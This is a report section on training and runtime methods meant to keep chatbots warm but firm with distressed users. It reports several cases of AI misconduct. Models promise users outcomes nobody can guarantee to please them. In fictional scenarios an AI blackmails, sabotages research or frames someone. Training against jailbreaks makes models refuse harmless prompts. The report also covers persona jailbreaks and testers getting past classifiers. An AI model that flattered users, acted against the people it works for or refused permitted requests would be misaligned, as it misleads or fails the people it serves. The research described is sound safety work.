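Several training methods can make a model firmer, and some reduce its helpfulness only slightly. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on single prompts or fictional dilemmas, so it is uncertain how well they would work after a user has confided in a model for an hour.

Training should aim for what clinicians call validation, which means acknowledging a person's feelings while keeping one's own judgement. Suppose the man in the bakery example asks the model to promise that his business will succeed. The table shows three possible replies, with invented scores out of 10 for warmth and firmness.

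| Reply | Warmth | Firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and firm: "Nobody can guarantee that a business will succeed." | 2 | 9 |
| Warm and yielding: "After all you've been through, you deserve this. I promise it will work." | 9 | 2 |
| Warm and firm: "Of course you want a promise after losing your job. I can't give you one, but we can work out how many loaves would cover the rent." | 8 | 9 |

Imagine a judge who combines the two scores:

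score = w × warmth + (1 − w) × firmness

where w is the weight on warmth, between 0 and 1. The cold reply scores 9 − 7w and the yielding reply scores 2 + 7w, so the yielding reply wins once w exceeds 0.5. If the judge sees only these two replies, no value of w can favour anything except coldness or a false promise.

The warm and firm reply scores 9 − w, which beats both the cold reply and the yielding reply for any w above 0 and below 0.875. At w = 0.6, for instance, the cold reply scores 4.8, the yielding reply 6.2, and the warm and firm reply 8.4. So a model may give in to distressed users because its judges never saw a reply that was both kind and honest, rather than because they cared too much about warmth.

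The training examples therefore have to include such replies. They also need pairs of equally sympathetic replies, only one of which makes the promise. When the yielding reply beats the cold one, training reinforces both its sympathy and its promise, because the comparison doesn't separate the two. Some examples should also show a model changing its mind when the user is right, or training will teach stubbornness.

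### What the counseling comparisons leave out

The counseling data from Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, shows how easily these contrasts can be left out. A warm and firm reply could enter the data only if one of the four models answering a message wrote it. The training data also excluded pairs whose average scores differed by less than a point. If two replies tie on six of the seven principles and are as far apart as the 5-point scale allows on the last, their averages differ by only 4/7, or about 0.57, so the pair is discarded. Adding an eighth principle for honesty wouldn't help, because it would add at most 4/8 to the gap.

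It makes sense to filter out pairs that are hard to tell apart, but this filter also removes pairs in which both replies are equally kind and one is more truthful, unless the difference affects several scores. Difficult conversations were also scarce, with only 529 of the 26,483 messages (2%) classed as crisis and safety.

General-purpose reward models can't be relied on to judge counseling replies. Zhang and colleagues tested three leading ones on pairs of replies, and the models picked the better reply 57.9%, 69.2% and 87.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models trained on the counseling pairs reached about 98%. Adding those pairs to a general collection also slightly improved a small reward model's score on a broad test, from 83.6% to 86.1%. Training can evidently make a reward model much better at judging counseling without making it worse at other things, but the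 model will learn only what the criteria cover.

### Knowing when to validate

A model could also learn to recognise when someone needs validation, instead of offering it by default. Pang and colleagues built a detector called MEGUMI for this purpose. It uses one program to represent the conversation's meaning and others to represent its emotion, then adjusts the balance between meaning and emotion for each case.

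The table compares it with two language models on about 12,800 test cases. Precision is the share of "validate" decisions that matched the labels, and recall is the share of moments labeled "validate" that the program found. The first row shows what a program would score by always deciding to validate, calculated from the label counts.

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always "validate" | 36.3% | 100% |
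| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.7% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 36.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 41.4% | 79.3% |
| MEGUMI | 51.1% | 66.1% |

Even after fine-tuning, Llama hardly did better than a program that always validates. MEGUMI was more selective, but nearly half of its decisions to validate disagreed with the labels, and it missed a third of the moments that called for validation. A chatbot that followed MEGUMI's decisions would sometimes be cold to people who needed sympathy.

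The labels are also debatable. Most came from an automatic classifier that checked whether the reply in the original dialogue was validating, so they record what listeners did rather than what helped. When native speakers judged 200 cases, they agreed with the labels 72% of the time and with each other only moderately (κ = 0.448). Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem. It would correctly indicate that the man with the bakery deserves validation, but it wouldn't address his wish for a promise.

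### The same answer with and without pressure

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user adds pressure. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a request the model already handles well. They record its answer, add a misleading cue to the request, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give the recorded answer anyway. The training answers always come from the current version of the model, so nobody has to write them by hand.

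They also tried making the model's internal activity consistent, by minimising

loss = average of | h(request with cue) − h₀(request alone) |²

where h is the list of activations in the model being trained, h₀ is the same list before training, and the average covers every layer and the tokens that the two versions of the request share at the end. A preliminary test suggested that this could work well. When the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into a small Gemma model as it read the version with the cue, it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training captured only about two fifths of that gain, reaching 64%.

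The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. With either one, the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 67.8% to about 80%, and its general knowledge didn't suffer. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and gained at most 3.2 points.

The methods differed much more on jailbreaks. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, including those from a comparison method that rewards the good answer and penalizes the bad one. The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

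| Training | Jailbreaks succeeding, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks succeeding, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent words | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Reward and penalty | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

Training Gemini for consistent words nearly eliminated one set of jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, up from almost none. The increase in refusals was smaller in the large Gemma 3 model. There, the same method cut successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak and didn't change on XSTest. The harmless sets are small, at 86 and 105 prompts, so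 Gemini's drop on XSTest amounts to ten prompts. Irpan and colleagues didn't use the usual remedy of mixing in harmless requests that the model should answer, but they expect it would reduce the problem.

The method is hard to adapt to rapport because it treats the added material as irrelevant, and much of an emotional conversation is relevant. The plain version would be a request on its own, and the pressured version would be the same request after an hour of confiding. But if a woman has just described her mother's death, the model shouldn't answer her next question in the words it would use with a stranger, and training it to do so would make it firm by teaching it to ignore her grief.

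A better target would keep the decision the model makes when it sees only the request, but let the wording change. For example, the model could answer the request alone, then rewrite that answer to acknowledge what the user had said. Someone would have to check that the rewritten answer preserved the decision. Developers would also have to distinguish pressure from evidence, because a story about a late grandfather's locked trunk can legitimately change the answer to a question about padlocks.

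The method also assumes that the model behaves well without the pressure. Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where it did, and warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. That may be an obstacle here, because if a model would already promise a stranger that a bakery will succeed, training it to be consistent would preserve the promise.

### Learning from steered answers

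Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, can also produce better training examples. Researchers steer the model away from sycophancy as it answers, collect the answers, and then train the model to give them without steering.

Claude agents used this method in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on ten kinds of failure, one at a time. According to Anthropic, 98% of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. They improved on the published technique by obtaining those answers through steering instead of prompting.

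Anthropic reports the results as the share of the "safety gap" closed. If training raises the rate at which a model avoids a failure from 60% to 90%, it has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score. Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations of several turns, and on larger models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy automatically.

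The agents had to discard any method that damaged the model's general abilities, but Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only a limited set of them. Such checks could easily miss a loss of warmth. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude away from "loving" made it less sycophantic but harsher, so training on steered answers could teach a model to be honest but unkind. Scoring those answers for coldness and keeping only the kind ones might avoid this. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

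Researchers can also steer a model during training. Irpan and colleagues mention earlier work on persona vectors that adds a steering vector to discourage a model from learning sycophancy. The vector pushes the model towards agreement while it trains on data that would otherwise teach it to agree, so training builds less of that tendency into the model's parameters. The researchers then remove the vector. In principle, this might let a model learn a friendly manner from affectionate conversations without also learning to agree. But it requires warmth and agreement to have separate directions inside the model, and the results for "loving" suggest that they overlap.

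### Teaching reasons and character

Anthropic has had more success teaching a model why to act a certain way than showing it what to do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, but its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these examples also behaved well, but it explained its reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.

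A smaller set of examples worked just as well and looked much more like counseling. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma they face and asks for advice. Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how it wants Claude to behave. The quality of the answers mattered far more than the subject of the conversations. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time with the rewriting step and 19% without it, which was barely less than before training.

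This supports the lesson of the bakery example. A first draft is often either cold or yielding, and rewriting can produce the missing reply that is both warm and firm. Kutasov and colleagues also tried picking examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for training at the time, but this worked even worse than the plain demonstrations. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these situations.

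Deleting the instruction before training could also help with warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for honesty and proportionate warmth, and it made four models less sycophantic but no colder. Those models can therefore write warm, firm replies when prompted to. A developer could collect such replies, remove the prompt, and train the model to write them without it.

Kutasov and colleagues also wrote about 12,000 stories to give the model a healthier picture of how an AI behaves. The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations, and the narration described what they were thinking. Many of the stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The behavior in these stories is close to what a warm and firm model would need to learn. Adding them to other documents about Claude's character reduced misconduct by a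 factor of 1.3 to 3, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychological content was responsible, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour is tied to the character called Claude. If persona drift during a long emotional talk turns the model into someone's confidant, what it learned as Claude may influence it less. Training on stories about many AIs is meant to improve the behaviour of other characters too.

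In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, after pre-training but before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. The same warm and firm replies might therefore teach one model to be honest and another merely to be polite, depending on how each has learned to understand them.

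All these experiments measured serious misconduct by AI agents, not warmth or rapport, so the improvement may not carry over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found this with the plain demonstrations, which improved scores on similar scenarios but not on separate audits. The advice examples did carry over from conversations to very different scenarios involving blackmail, but a developer would have to test whether they also carry over to the twentieth message from a frightened user.

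### What developers say they want

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidelines that try to separate kindness from agreement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes its own role in training as crucial. Amanda Askell, one of its lead authors, told Axios that when Claude has to say something hard to hear, it shouldn't be harsh or mean, and that saying it well is a way of showing care for the person. On this view, honesty is part of warmth, so a judge who shared it would lower the false promise's warmth score too in the invented scores.

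OpenAI revised its guidelines, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes them around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and showing care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. That definition doesn't require a model to be soothing. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is also a reason not to make them dependent on a chatbot.

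Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". The revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the model's judgement, including how warm to be with different people.

The part of the Spec that matters most for rapport is a new one on considering context carefully, which explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what a person wants. This is good advice for most users, but it leaves a hard problem, because an hour of confiding gives the model evidence about a person's needs and also puts pressure on it. A model that reads context well should become more helpful to the owner of a locked trunk without becoming more willing to promise that a bakery will succeed.

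Examples would have to teach that difference, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the spec's new examples don't. In these examples, several considerations favor the same answer, so they don't show what to do when considerations conflict. The criticism applies to training data generally. If the kind answer is also the honest one in every example, a model can learn only one of those values and still get every example right.

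The Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but they don't fully follow it yet. The company acknowledged this when it published the revision, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the Spec's principles.

### What the companies' figures can show

The improvements in sensitive conversations that OpenAI reported in 2025 and 2026, described earlier, suggest that training can help a good deal, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible. They also measure only how often a model gives undesirable replies, not whether it stays warm. A chatbot that answered every sad message with a hotline number would produce few undesirable replies by most definitions, but many people would find it useless. To show that a model had become firmer without becoming colder,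 a company would have to publish a second figure from the same conversations, such as the share of users with acceptable requests who got real help, or how often clinicians judged a reply dismissive.

Anthropic tested a much cheaper alternative to its usual alignment training. It had Claude Sonnet 5 agents correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of that training. Within 60 hours, and with just over 2,000 training examples, the agents closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score combines several kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how either version treats a person in distress. But if a few thousand good examples can close that much of the gap, a careful set of warm and firm replies may not need to be very large.

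### When firmness turns into coldness

Training a model to be firm can hurt people who would never have asked for anything dangerous. Therapists use validation because it has benefits of its own. Pang and colleagues cite studies in which validating remarks reduced the pain that chronic-pain patients reported and helped young people stay in mental health care. If a model withholds sympathy to guard against manipulation, users lose these benefits, and someone who gets a stiff reply to a first, hesitant disclosure may not make another.

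Distressed people are also likely to trigger needless refusals, because their harmless requests can look dangerous. A parent who asks how many tablets of a medicine are poisonous may have just found an open bottle beside a toddler. Irpan and colleagues found that training against jailbreaks can increase refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious, though their prompts didn't come from people in distress. Changing a model's instructions can also have side effects. Gemini became much colder when Pulipaka and colleagues told it to prioritise accuracy.

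The needless refusals that firmness training adds can outnumber the lapses it prevents, even if the rate of needless refusals rises only slightly. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 emotional conversations contain a request the model should decline, and the other 9,900 contain only acceptable ones. Training lowers the share of bad requests the model grants from 40% to 10%, which prevents 30 lapses, but it also raises refusals of acceptable requests from 1% to 3%, which turns away 198 more people. The training is then worthwhile only if a lapse does, on average, more than 6.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

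That condition is easy to meet for instructions that could get someone killed, but it may not be for a careless promise about a bakery. So developers have good reason to train a model to be firmer on some requests than others, and to avoid making it guarded with everyone because of a few terrible transcripts.

Changing what training rewards can soften the trade-off. Safe completions, a training method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, grades the content of a reply instead of whether the model refused. The model can then help with the safe part of a request and leave out the rest, so the worried parent gets the poison control number and advice on what to do while waiting, even if the model is cautious about exact doses. A model trained this way can still give too much information to someone who lies about their purpose.

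Testing whether firmness training makes a model colder would take closely matched pairs of messages from people in distress. One message in each pair would contain a request the model should grant, and the other a request it should decline. Clinicians could score every reply for helpfulness, tone and lapses, before and after the training. A method that reduced lapses on the requests the model should decline, but made its replies to the others less helpful or less kind, would leave some of the people it was supposed to protect worse off.

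## What can be done while the conversation is under way?

A company can change the model's internal activity, the text it reads or the model that replies during a conversation. OpenAI has used routing and break reminders in ChatGPT, and Anthropic has tried classifiers on real traffic, but their published figures don't show how much each measure helps distressed users. Activation capping and reminders of the model's role have worked in experiments, while rechecking a request without the earlier conversation has only been proposed.

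### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to stop a model from moving too far from its assistant character, as measured by the Assistant Axis. As the model processes each token, the method replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection (the model's score on the axis), and τ is a floor chosen in advance.

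Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on the projection. Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference is −3, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −3v. This adds 3 along the axis and raises the projection to 5. If the projection were 7, the difference would be 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 would be 0, and nothing would change.

With only two activations and v = (0.8, 0.6), the activations (1, 2) have a projection of 2, and capping raises it to 5 by changing them to (3.4, 3.8). Capping doesn't change the part of the activations at right angles to the axis. This is a reason to hope that warmth survives, because in Qwen the contrast between empathetic and blunt characters seemed to lie mostly in a separate direction. But later layers build on the changed activations, so the effects can spread to other directions.

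Lu and colleagues capped two models and found they had to cap several neighbouring layers at once. The best results came from layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tried four floors and chose the 25th percentile of the projections in a large collection of replies. Because this floor was close to the assistant's average, capping probably makes many small changes to ordinary replies, although Anthropic calls it a light-touch intervention that leaves most behaviour untouched.

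The researchers tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character likely to comply. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Without capping, these prompts had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 36%.

Capping did not lower the models' overall performance on four ability tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. Lu and colleagues included the emotional intelligence test, EQ-Bench, because they suspected that capping might weaken soft skills. But they used the same tests to choose the settings, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping preserves these abilities.

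EQ-Bench is also weak evidence about warmth. Its 171 problems ask a model to judge how strongly characters in a dialogue feel various emotions, and a model can judge feelings accurately but still reply coldly. The case studies are more informative. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it was more measured and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. But Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped replies were the best possible, and they didn't ask clinicians or users to compare the warmth of the two versions.

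Capping can be used only by people who can alter a model's activations, such as the developer of a closed model or anyone who runs an open one. The public can try it in a research demo, but Lu and colleagues list its use in real products as an open problem. Capping could also make the model more distant just when a distressed user confides in it.

### Rechecking a request without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo propose that a safety system judge the latest request a second time, without the earlier conversation. A false pretext built up over several messages would then not affect the second judgement.

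A model could answer a request only if it would comply both with and without the conversation history. The researchers haven't tested this defence, but their comparison of the two conditions suggests how well it might work. The attack's success rate couldn't exceed the lower of the two rates. For GPT-4o mini, almost no requests about illegal activities would succeed. For GPT-4o, the rate could still be as high as 27.4%, because the model often complied with the request alone.

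What the user said earlier in the conversation may also be true. A parent who found an open pill bottle beside a toddler might mention it a few messages before asking how many tablets are dangerous. Without that message, the question looks much more worrying, and a refusal could delay help.

Earlier messages can also reveal danger. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) reproduces a test in which someone mentions having lost their job and asks for a list of tall bridges, which GPT-5 provided. Both remarks were in the same message. If the job loss had come up an hour earlier, a check of only the final message would have missed it.

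For this reason, OpenAI has instead given ChatGPT more history. In May 2026, it described "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In internal tests across several conversations, the updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous in a later conversation.

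A developer could combine the two approaches by letting the earlier conversation make the model more careful with any request, but less careful only when a lie would do little harm. Someone locked out of their own trunk would still get help, but a cover story wouldn't make it easier to get instructions for a weapon. Any company that builds on a model can try this, since it decides how much of the transcript to send. It would need a second call to the model and a way to decide which requests are too dangerous for the user's explanation to matter.

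### Reminding the model of its role

Reminders can slow drift, and their content seems to matter more than their timing. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four AI judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four turns. Average scores began between 26 and 28 and fell as the models gradually slipped out of character.

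The researchers gave some models a two-sentence reminder of their role and others the whole role description again. These reminders came either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved more than about four points from where it started. In a fifth version, another model compared the student's recent and earlier behaviour and wrote a specific correction.

| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Slowing of drift |
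|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When drift appeared | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole description | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole description | When drift appeared | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When drift appeared | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding models in response to drift had no clear overall advantage over reminding them on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the reminder came only after the behaviour had changed. Models reminded in response to drift also typically got four or five reminders, while those given the same reminders on the fixed schedule got three.

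The specific corrections did much better, but the comparison favours them because the model that wrote them had access to the 18 symptom ratings that the researchers also used to measure success. Some of the improvement may therefore come from targeting those ratings. The fixed reminders seem to have had only a brief effect. Scores held roughly steady over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one, although the five-point figure includes the early drop before any reminders.

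These models were drifting from an assigned character, while the worry about emotional conversations is that a model will drift from its default character. Leins and colleagues left out the default character because earlier work had found little drift in it.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied the default character using 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on code. They copied each session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, so the test didn't affect the original. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it had no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python as its favourite programming language. On one long session, 17 of 23 models became less like their usual selves by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with the same models after meaningless text of equal length.

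Compaction, in which a program shortens a long session so that the agent can continue, didn't reliably reverse this. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model of its role and gave an example of the desired kind of answer did reverse it in nearly all the models tested, and the effect didn't noticeably fade during the tests. But tests with placebo exchanges suggested that much of the benefit came from the interruption rather than the reminder. The result differs from that of Lu and colleagues, who found that coding conversations kept models close to their assistant character. Their conversations were much shorter, and they measured the models' internal activity rather than the wording of replies.

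Anyone who writes a chatbot's instructions can add reminders, and a user can type one. Neither study tested reminders on distressed people or in a live product. The assistant manner that Ding and colleagues restored is rather impersonal, and a sudden return to it could hurt someone who has just described a death in the family. A specific correction might do less harm, such as an instruction in the bakery example to keep comforting the man but not to promise that his business will succeed.

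### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

A separate program can monitor the conversation and intervene if a reply becomes dangerous. Anthropic's earlier system checked the user's message and the model's reply separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange classifier that replaced it, which checks the reply in the context of the user's message as the model writes it.

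Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be due to chance, because at the old rate the testers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Cunningham and colleagues then cut the computation this required by a factor of more than 40. In their final version, a simple program screens every exchange using the model's internal activity and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger check. When they ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past it, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

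The system looks for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Distress is harder to classify because the line between good and bad replies is less clear. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Serious cases are also rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 450 real cases and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags would be right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the rest, about 47% would be right.

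When a classifier flags a conversation, blocking the reply makes sense for weapons, but a distress classifier that is triggered by mistake could cut off a helpful conversation mid-sentence. A gentler system could use the flag to add a specific reminder or bring in a different model. App makers can run a classifier that reads only text, as Adler did with the Brooks transcripts, but one that reads a model's internal activity requires access to the model.

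### Routing and breaks

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen another one. In its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). By then, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had widened the plan to cover any sensitive or emotional topic.

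Routing to another model lets the conversation continue, but the new model reads the same transcript, including any flattery or promises from the previous model. Reasoning doesn't make a model immune to persuasion either. Persuasion worked in the 2026 experiments by Meincke and colleagues, even though all three models reasoned before answering. Routing can also feel like a rebuff to someone who confides a painful memory and gets a reply in a different voice, with no explanation unless they ask which model wrote it.

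By October 2025, OpenAI was using routing in ChatGPT. It had introduced routing alongside a new version of GPT-5 and wider access to crisis hotlines, so the improvements it reported don't show how much routing contributed. Only the company that runs the service can switch models in this way, although an app maker with access to several models could build something similar.

OpenAI also added gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. These may help a tired person sleep or call a friend, but if the user returns to the same chat, the earlier messages are still part of the model's input. Starting a new chat removes them, but the user then has to explain everything again. OpenAI has not reported how often people take the suggested breaks or whether they feel better afterwards.

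A hard limit, like the five turns Microsoft once allowed Bing, prevents very long conversations but also cuts off people who need help. An abrupt refusal when someone mentions suicide also cuts them off. Morrin compares this with a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines, an unplanned disconnection can interrupt efforts to calm someone down. Morrin acknowledges that these findings don't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. But they are a good reason to test how a chatbot ends a conversation as carefully as how it replies.

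### Judging the whole conversation

Most safety tests for mental health chatbots score a single reply, usually the last, so they can miss harm that develops gradually. Suppose a judge scores each of six replies to a person with a delusion, giving 0 if the reply brings the person back to reality, 1 if it goes along with the delusion and 2 if it makes the delusion worse. One chatbot scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and another scores 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 0. A test that scores only the final reply rates them equally, although the second chatbot went along with the delusion or made it worse in the four replies before it.

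Morrin's article, which appeared in *JMIR Mental Health* in April 2026, proposes treating the whole dialogue as the thing to assess. It draws on Psychosis-bench, a set of 12-turn scenarios that already uses the scale above, and suggests several other things to record at each turn:

| What to log | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Delusions | Whether the reply corrects, continues or strengthens the belief |
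| Harmful plans | Whether the reply refuses, helps or encourages |
| Safety steps | When the chatbot first suggests outside help, and whether it keeps doing so |
| The user's certainty | Whether it rises or falls |
| Contradictions | Whether the chatbot resolves or ignores them when challenged |
| Personal memories | Whether recalling them leads to validation and then escalation |
| Urge to continue | Signs that the user finds it hard to stop |

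Researchers could calculate how many turns usually pass before the first warning sign and compare that number across settings. To show that a model wears down, they would need to find that a conversation with no warning sign so far is more likely to produce one at turn 15 than at turn 5.

Companies have started to publish results of this kind. In October 2025, OpenAI released a 40-turn test involving requests for instructions on suicide and self-harm. Morrin reports that the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable. Anthropic published results from long conversations that December, but only as overall scores.

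Even these tests are short compared with harmful conversations that continue for weeks, so Morrin recommends checking short tests against much longer conversations. Morrin also recommends measuring people as well as text, because two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. After a conversation, researchers could ask how certain the person feels, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how much they want to continue. They could also find out how the person slept that night.

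Developers and outside researchers can do this kind of assessment if they have the transcripts. They can use simulated users so that distressed people don't have to take part. Studying real users requires their consent and careful protection of their privacy, especially if researchers link conversations to health records, as Morrin suggests. Parts of the approach exist, but Morrin's article proposes the full combination without testing it.

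A company could also use the turn-by-turn record during the conversation, for example to suggest human support earlier. Morrin warns that too many interruptions could seem intrusive and drive people away. Leins and colleagues' results suggest using the record mainly to decide what a correction should address. If the record shows that a chatbot has comforted someone five times without mentioning anyone else in their life, the next reply could be just as kind but also ask whom they might call.
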